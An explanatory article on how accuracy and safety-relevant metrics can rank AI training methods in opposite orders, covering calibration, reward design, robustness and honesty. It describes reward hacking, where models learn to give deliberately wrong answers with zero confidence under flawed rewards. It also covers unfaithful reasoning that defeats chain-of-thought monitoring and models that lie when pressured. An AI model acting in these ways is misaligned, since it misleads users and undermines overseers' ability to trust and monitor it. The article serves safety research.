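# When safety-relevant and capability metrics disagree about which training method is better

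## What it means for two metrics to rank training methods in opposite orders

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further using one of several methods. They usually compare two methods by applying both and measuring each resulting model's accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Accuracy is a capability metric, which measures how often a model does a task correctly. Safety-relevant metrics measure properties that make errors or misuse less likely, or at least easier to catch, such as how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right, or whether it refuses the requests it should. Sometimes the method that produces the more accurate model scores worse on a safety-relevant metric.

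*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of metrics in conflict. It compares two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. A typical question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010. An automatic grader marks every response as right, wrong or not attempted. Declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

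| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is two points better on accuracy but 49 points worse on error rate. Accuracy scores abstentions and wrong answers as zero, which rewards guessing, so the column where the two models differ most does not affect the score.

Two metrics rank training methods in opposite orders, in the strict sense, only if method A beats method B on one metric and loses to it on the other, each time by more than the noise. In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini leads in accuracy by only two points, and both figures are rounded. If the questions count as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the lead is a little over two standard errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced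 SimpleQA, also estimates that around 3% of the questions are faulty, though a faulty question hurts both models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the doubt by reporting a rerun of the same questions on both models. Accuracy was 20.6% for o4-mini and 16.0% for the other model, and the error rates were 76.8% and 20.8%. Chance alone would produce an accuracy gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

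Many apparent reversals fail this test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main scored 46% on SimpleQA, against 44% for the older GPT-4o, but did slightly worse on three of four tests of resistance to prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Those deficits are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points, and OpenAI describes the two models as close to parity on these tests. Differences this small don't support a claim that the metrics rank the models in opposite orders.

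Noise can also leave the capability ranking uncertain. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) added a stage of reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned from worked examples, and tested it on diagnosing failed training runs. The score rose by 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.51, which includes zero. If a safety-relevant metric had dropped at the same time, the drop would be worth knowing about, but the two metrics would not have ranked the methods in opposite orders, because the capability ranking was not established.

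### Pareto dominance

When two metrics disagree, some comparisons still have a clear answer. One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Take three invented methods, scored on 100 questions each:

| Method | Right (higher is better) | Wrong (lower is better) | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 74 | 8 | 18 |
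| C | 72 | 12 | 16 |

B dominates C: it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Anyone who cares about these two metrics and nothing else can drop C, without deciding how much each metric matters. (A does not dominate C, since A makes more errors, but one dominating rival is enough.)

Going from A to B gives up six right answers and avoids seven wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does, which the table doesn't show. If the harm and the good are equal, B is just ahead, 66 to 65. If wrong answers do no harm, A is clearly better. Someone has to judge how to weigh the two based on how the model will be used.

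Combining the two columns into a single number still requires a judgement about how to weigh them, and reasonable formulas can produce opposite rankings from the same responses. In SimpleQA's first results, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and mostly abstained on the rest. GPT-4o leads 38.4 to 35.0 on their F-score, the harmonic mean of the share right overall and the share right among attempted questions. Claude leads −7.2 to −22.6 if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

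### Three training methods

Most comparisons in this field are between two of three methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to imitate them. This works where someone can write down the right response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that for properties like tone or harmlessness there often isn't a single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better.

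Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons. Annotators choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each response a score r. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ converts any difference to a number between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to produce responses with a high r, minus a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. The penalty matters because r is only an estimate of what people want, and a model trained too hard to increase r produces responses that score well but that people dislike, such as long-winded ones.

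Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward is less noisy than human preference, but it is also narrow. Liu and colleagues note that it does not directly encode goals such as helpfulness or safety. The training signal is more or less the capability metric, so comparing accuracy tests the method on what it optimises.

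### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that this is separate from accuracy. Two models can both be right 90% of the time, but the first may be visibly unsure about the answers it gets wrong while the second sounds equally certain about everything. A user can double-check the first model's doubtful answers but can't tell which of the second model's answers to check. A chain of automated steps that relies on the second model's confidence to decide whether to act or to stop and ask will carry its mistakes forward.

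Two formulas do most of the measuring. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

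$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Here are five answers from three invented models, each of which gets the same three right:

| Answer | Correct? | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
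| **ECE** | | 0.18 | 0 | 0.14 |
| **Brier** | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

For model P, the three answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.233. The two answers at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The average gap, weighted by group size, is (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average to 0.27.

Model Q states 0.6 every time, which equals its overall accuracy, so it gets a perfect ECE while giving the user no help in spotting errors. Model R separates right answers from wrong ones almost completely but gets a worse ECE than Q. The Brier score puts R far ahead because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all five of R's answers into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.14 to 0.02. Even two calibration metrics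 can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, so anyone who claims that a method "hurts calibration" needs to name the metric.

A calibration comparison also needs to state where the confidence comes from. Researchers can read it from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, ask the model to state a percentage, or infer it from hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Calibration also can't stand in for the error rate in the SimpleQA table because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

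### Faithfulness, honesty and robustness

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that the user thinks the answer is B, and the model writes three paragraphs of chemistry ending in B. If it would have answered B whatever the paragraphs contained, they had no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written reasoning, and sets out conditions for its absence. The reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, it should contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it should change the answer, which is the condition the chemistry example fails.

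Developers can monitor a model for safety by reading its reasoning to look for bad intentions or shortcuts, but they learn little if the reasoning did not drive the behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reviews how researchers test whether it did. They cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it, paraphrase it, or plant a hint in the prompt. These tests measure somewhat different things, and a model that looks faithful on them can still be hard to monitor if it leaves a key factor out of its reasoning.

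A model is honest when its assertions match what it represents as true, and accurate when what it represents as true matches the world. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. One of its items is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that gives 11.4% whenever it is asked neutrally, but writes that the rate was below 5% in publicity for a client who would like a smaller number, would be accurate but dishonest. A second model that gives 9% in both cases would be inaccurate but honest. More training on facts would correct the second model's error but would not make the first model honest. The first model is also more worrying, because its operators cannot rely on its reports even on subjects where its neutral answers are accurate.

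It is contentious to say that a model "believes" something, and Ren and colleagues define belief operationally, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These models came from several companies with different training recipes, so the correlations show that accuracy and honesty can diverge, but not what causes either. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

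Robustness means keeping performance when an adversary alters the inputs or when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The adversarial tests in OpenAI's system card include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or email that the model will read. An average score on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of resistance to either, because the attacker chooses the input. Sagtani and Garg tested robustness to a change in distribution on a held-out set of unfamiliar tasks, where the extra reinforcement learning did give a detectable gain of 0.33 points. Appropriate refusal means declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and both need testing because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak but is useless.

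### Comparing methods and comparing models

A clean comparison of training methods starts from the same base model and holds the data and computing budget fixed, so that only the method can explain a difference. Released models differ in many ways at once. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports both a controlled comparison and a comparison of released models, run at OpenAI to study whether to train a model to refuse suspicious requests outright or to give as much help as it safely can. The controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining text and training recipe except for the safety training. The released pair, o3 and GPT-5's thinking model, also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The patterns were similar in both pairs, which is reassuring about the products, but only the controlled pair could have shown that the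 safety training was responsible.

It is hard to give two training methods equal budgets. In a pilot, Sagtani and Garg found that training on 1,200 worked examples raised a model's score on the hard part of their test from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it only to 0.314. The small gain from reinforcement learning may reflect the short run at least as much as the method.

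On the public leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This disagreement matters to a customer choosing between the two models, but it is almost no evidence about training methods, since two companies built the models from scratch in their own ways. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, whereas OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. By the leaderboard's formula, the SimpleQA pair would have hallucination rates of 99% and 33%, rather than 75% and 26%.

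That SimpleQA pair is also a comparison of models. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, and used reinforcement learning to train both to reason. For the GPT-5 generation, it changed the safety training, specifically aimed to reduce factual errors, and probably changed much else, so no one outside the company can tell which change produced the 52% abstention rate.

The rerun shows that the newer model's lower accuracy did not come from a lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The newer model almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its error rate was still lower, at 76.7% against 79.3%, so both metrics now favored the newer model.

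## Theory: when accuracy must conflict with another property, and when it need not

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed the disagreement between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the SimpleQA questions had not forced it. Other disagreements are harder to remove. For some tasks, the data rule out any model that is both highly accurate and robust, whatever the training method. For others, such a model exists, but developers lack the data or model size to reach it. Sometimes the training objective causes the conflict, because it rewards accuracy but not the other property, or rewards the other property in a way that also rewards wrong answers. Knowing the cause helps developers avoid remedies that can't work, such as collecting more data when the reward is at fault or changing the reward when the data are.

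### When the data force a conflict

The best-known example is an artificial task from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). A classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, from numbers called features. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. Each of the other d features equals y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

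With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any one of them gives the right label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average's expected value is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. This change is tiny next to the noise and far too small to turn a +1 into a −1, so the strong feature remains informative. But when the label is +1, the adversary can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average of the weak features is then right only about 0.1% of the time.

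One might hope for a clever mixture of the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that none does much better. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and one that is 96% accurate on at most 76%. At 95% accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves both.

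The proof turns on the inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. Without an attack, this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are right. Under attack it happens 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The attacked weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label, so the classifier can't tell the two situations apart and has to treat them alike. Suppose it follows the strong feature on a share u of these inputs. That costs 0.05u in ordinary accuracy, so a classifier that is allowed only 1% errors can afford u = 0.2 at most. Under attack it is then right on 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of inputs. (It could also go against both kinds of feature when they agree, but this costs far more ordinary accuracy than it gains under attack.)

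The bound covers every possible classifier, including the best one given exact knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot overcome it. With slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that two training methods rank in opposite orders on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training, which alters each training input in the most damaging way allowed before the model learns from it, gives 95% on both.

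Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put this in a general form. They split the error rate under attack into natural error, the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right until an adversary pushes them across the line between classes. In the artificial task, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while a classifier using only the strong feature has 5% and 0%. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give the boundary error. A classifier could in principle have almost no error of either kind, so whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data.

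### Whether real images are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distance between any two images of different classes in each of four standard image collections. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Limits on attackers in this field normally use the same measure.

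| Images | Attacker's usual limit | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every gap is more than twice the attacker's limit, excluding a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels (three examples out of 73,257 in SVHN).

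Twice the limit is enough separation. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. If an adversary moves a picture of a dog by less than r, the result is still less than r from the class of dogs. It is also more than r from every other class, because otherwise the original picture would have been less than 2r from an image in another class. The classifier therefore still labels it a dog, and by the same argument it labels every image correctly, with or without an attack.

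This proof doesn't apply to the artificial task because the task's classes overlap. The strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong label, and the noise in the weak features has no upper limit. The adversary can also change the weak features enough to make them look exactly like those of the opposite label, whereas the usual attacks on images make changes much smaller than the gaps between classes.

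The proof depends on every image that could belong to each class, though, and a dataset is only a sample. Two classes could be closer together in images outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that such images must be rare if they don't appear in the test sets. They also point out that an attacker could do much more than make small changes to pixels. And the proof shows that the classifier exists, but not how to train it.

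Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that an accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark. They argued that ordinary models may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training removes. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They still differ on why robust image models lose accuracy in practice. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, and the measured gaps for these four datasets support that explanation. Neither proof settles much about language models, because a jailbreak is a differently worded prompt and it is not obvious what would count as a small distance between two prompts.

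### Too little data or too small a model

If a classifier can be both accurate and robust, something must be stopping developers from building it. One possible reason is that robustness learned in training generalises poorly to new images. Yang and colleagues found that after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network withstood attacks on 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones.

Whether accuracy conflicts with robustness can also depend on the size of the network. On MNIST, a strong setting of TRADES made a small network much more robust than ordinary training did, but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. In a larger network, TRADES still greatly improved robustness, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The two metrics therefore disagree about which method is better only on the small network.

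*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training removes the conflict in one simple case, linear regression without noise. In this method, a model trained in the ordinary way labels unlabelled examples, and robust training then uses them along with the original data.

However, more data does not steadily narrow the accuracy gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but began to lower it as the training set grew. A shortage of data could still explain the gap on real images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes another team's simulations in which, against a weak adversary, the gap first widens with more data and then shrinks, vanishing in the limit. Real image datasets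 may still be small enough that adding data widens the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

Language models have their own version of the problem. OpenAI's 2025 paper considers base models, which have learned to predict text and had no further training, and facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The full bound is

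$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. Calibration here means something narrower than in the rest of this field. It compares how much probability the model and the training text put on the strings the model finds likely, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. The bound applies to base models only. A system that looked up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors at all, but its δ would be large.

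### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Further training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages it. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

On 1,000 questions about the birthdays of people the model knows nothing about, guessing gets about 3 right and 997 wrong, while abstaining gets none right and none wrong, so the guesser has higher accuracy. OpenAI's proof that guessing is the best policy under this grading holds whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as the model knows how the grading works and some answer can earn the point. Search tools don't change the result, because guessing is still best whenever the search finds nothing.

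The argument is mainly about evaluations, but RLVR typically uses the same 0-or-1 score as its reward, so the incentive applies in training too. The proof shows which policy is best, but not how close a particular training run will get to it.

The argument is also about abstaining, which is slightly different from stating confidence. If a model adds "I'm 60% sure" to its answer, it gets the same 0-or-1 reward as if it had said "100% sure." This reward therefore neither encourages nor penalizes overconfidence.

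### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that takes the number into account. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score of a single answer.

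A Brier penalty alone can favor wrong answers. A model that reports 50% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.25, whereas one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence receives none. The second model would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for correct answers is large enough to prevent this.

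Suppose an answer is right with probability p. If it is right, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and if it is wrong, −q². The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer the model gives, the subtracted term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. It then earns p², which increases with p, so it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

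Suppose a model has one candidate answer with a 70% chance of being right and another with a 20% chance. Giving the first answer with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average. Claiming 100% confidence lowers the average to 0.40. The second answer earns an average of 0.04 when given with 20% confidence, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0 when given with 0% confidence.

Guessing still increases the expected reward, but only slightly. A blind guess at a birthday, labelled with its true probability of 1 in 365, receives less than 0.00001 on average. The theorem therefore guarantees a model that labels its guesses as guesses, but not one that abstains. Such a model could still have a very high error rate on a test like SimpleQA, where the labels don't affect the score.

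The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the grader can tell which, and that the model has some usable estimate of its chance of being right. It describes the best policy on the training questions, so experiments must show whether a real model reaches that policy and stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR roughly matched RLVR's accuracy on the training task and was much better calibrated.

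### Why log loss fails

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, and one might expect any of them to do. The best-known alternative is log loss, which would make the reward

$$R = c + c\ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

For any given answer, the model still scores best by reporting its true confidence. But an answer given with an honest 50% confidence now scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

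Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty causes the same trouble. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under each scheme:

| Chance of being right | Brier (RLCR) | Brier, double weight | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any answer the model is less than about 65% sure of. With the double Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%.

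The problem with log loss appears at very low confidence. An answer given with 1% confidence gets a reward of −3.6 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. The model is penalized heavily for being right because it had said it was almost certainly wrong. Under RLCR the same two rewards are 0.02 and −0.0001, so a right answer still gets the higher reward. The difference between the two rewards matters because it is the rate at which expected reward changes as the chance of being right rises, for a model whose stated confidence equals that chance.

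### Which rewards are safe from deliberate errors

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, turned this into a general test. They let the reward be any smooth function f(q) for a right answer and any smooth g(q) for a wrong one, and call a scheme "non-hackable" if it never pays to misstate confidence or to be wrong on purpose. They prove that a scheme qualifies exactly when it meets two conditions:

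$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \;\text{ for all } q \text{ between 0 and 1}, \qquad f(q) \ge g(q) \;\text{ as } q \to 0$$

The first condition makes honest confidence the best report. It also ensures that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so if a correct answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does at every confidence level. If the expression in the first condition is always strictly below zero, honesty and effort are strictly better than the alternatives, as with RLCR. The plain 0-or-1 reward meets the conditions only in the weak sense, since it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

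Mathematically, this adds less to Damani and colleagues' result than it might seem. They had already shown that a scheme combining a constant reward λ for a right answer with a proper scoring rule S works if and only if S(p,1) − S(p,0) never exceeds λ, and a reward that varies with confidence can be folded into S. But the new form is easier to check, and it makes clear that a penalty can grow without limit, which Damani and colleagues' description of the safe rules as "bounded" might seem to rule out. For example, Tan and colleagues give a scheme with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which penalizes confident errors without limit and still passes, because the only dangerous penalty is one for being right at low confidence.

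Tan and colleagues also connect these schemes to the guessing argument. They consider an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only for someone more than t confident. They prove that a weighted sum of the scores from such exams, taken over all values of t, is a non-hackable scheme if the weights are continuous and non-negative and keep the total finite. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is therefore like giving the model an exam with a randomly chosen penalty for errors and using its stated confidence to decide whether it answers.

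These results concern incentives, and a model may never learn during training that deliberate errors increase its reward. Damani and colleagues tried log loss on a toy problem where a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and has to predict the next. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. It scored 0% accuracy with perfect calibration, while the Brier version reached 34% accuracy. The log-loss model did not collapse this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents, where it answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

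Tan and colleagues did find it on realistic tasks, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Their accuracy figures include these:

| Test questions | 0-or-1 reward | Brier (RLCR) | Brier, double weight | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| HotpotQA with documents removed, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| HotpotQA with documents removed, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
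| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The scheme that passes the test has accuracy close to the plain reward's in every row. The two that fail it lose accuracy in most rows, and on HotpotQA the relative loss is greatest on the hard questions, as one would expect if the model answers wrongly on purpose where its confidence is lowest. But the theory doesn't predict when this will happen. On hard BigMath problems the model was right only about a third of the time, so under the double Brier penalty a deliberate error should often have earned more reward than an attempt at the right answer, yet accuracy didn't change. A partial collapse, unlike the total one on DeepMath, could go undetected, particularly if overall accuracy is rising for other reasons.

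*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that gradients conflict during RLVR, meaning that the weight change that would most improve accuracy works against the one that would most improve calibration. This is compatible with the RLCR theorem, which concerns only the best policy, not how training reaches it. The paper proposes rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and applying each reward only to its own part of the output. Damani and colleagues tried something similar, starting from a model already trained with RLVR and applying a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held up, but calibration was worse than with RLCR. They suspect that learning the two together helps both, though they also think the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point.

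## Experiments on accuracy and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training, which included RLHF. The comparison uses part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The report plots the probability the model assigned to each answer option, A to D, against how often options with that probability were correct. The two generally matched for the base model, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

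Post-training had little effect on accuracy on questions of this kind. The base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams. The base model was better calibrated and no less accurate, so the two metrics don't rank the models in opposite orders. RLHF did greatly improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. If TruthfulQA were the capability metric, the two metrics would disagree, but the accuracy gain and the calibration loss would come from different questions.

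The plots also measure confidence only by the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its words. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models trained with RLHF are better calibrated when they state their confidence as a percentage than when researchers read it from those probabilities. So the plots don't show whether post-training made GPT-4 less reliable when users asked how sure it was.

### RLVR and RLCR on HotpotQA

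Later experiments mostly concern RLVR, and they control the comparison better. Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the open base model Qwen2.5-7B, one with RLVR's 0-or-1 reward and the other with RLCR's reward, which includes a Brier penalty. Both trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs, two of which are usually needed to answer it. The researchers removed one of those two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, to give the models good reason to be unsure.

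The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths. The RLCR model stated its confidence as it had learned to do. The RLVR model had never learned to state its confidence, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence after its response, and the model completed it with a number from 0 to 100.

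| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other datasets it was wrong 46% of the time, with an ECE of 0.46. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and nearly all the RLVR model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model scored 0.50 and the RLCR model 0.69.

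RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from the base model's 0.53, because the model got more answers right while remaining very confident. On the other datasets, which the model had not trained on, RLVR hardly changed accuracy and raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, so the complaint that it damages calibration holds for those tasks in this experiment. RLCR's higher accuracy on them comes almost entirely from the two maths datasets.

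CommonsenseQA is an exception to the average result, because RLCR was worse calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.30 against 0.09 for RLVR. Both models were right about 91% of the time. RLVR's constant high confidence was therefore close to its actual accuracy, while RLCR was mostly underconfident. RLCR's confidence was still far more useful for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50 for RLVR.

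### Whether a 0.9-point gap exceeds noise

RLVR's 0.9-point lead on HotpotQA is a difference of nine correct answers out of 1,000. Damani and colleagues report a 95% margin of about three points on each accuracy figure, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. Because both models answered the same questions, a more sensitive test is to compare them only on the questions that exactly one of them got right. A lead of nine would be statistically significant only if there were about 21 such questions or fewer. There are almost certainly many more, since the models were trained separately and each missed more than a third of the questions.

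On HotpotQA, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21 ± 0.01, compared with 0.37 ± 0.03 for the other method, a difference much larger than the uncertainty in either score. RLCR therefore greatly improved calibration, and any loss of accuracy was too small to detect, so accuracy and calibration do not rank the two methods in opposite orders.

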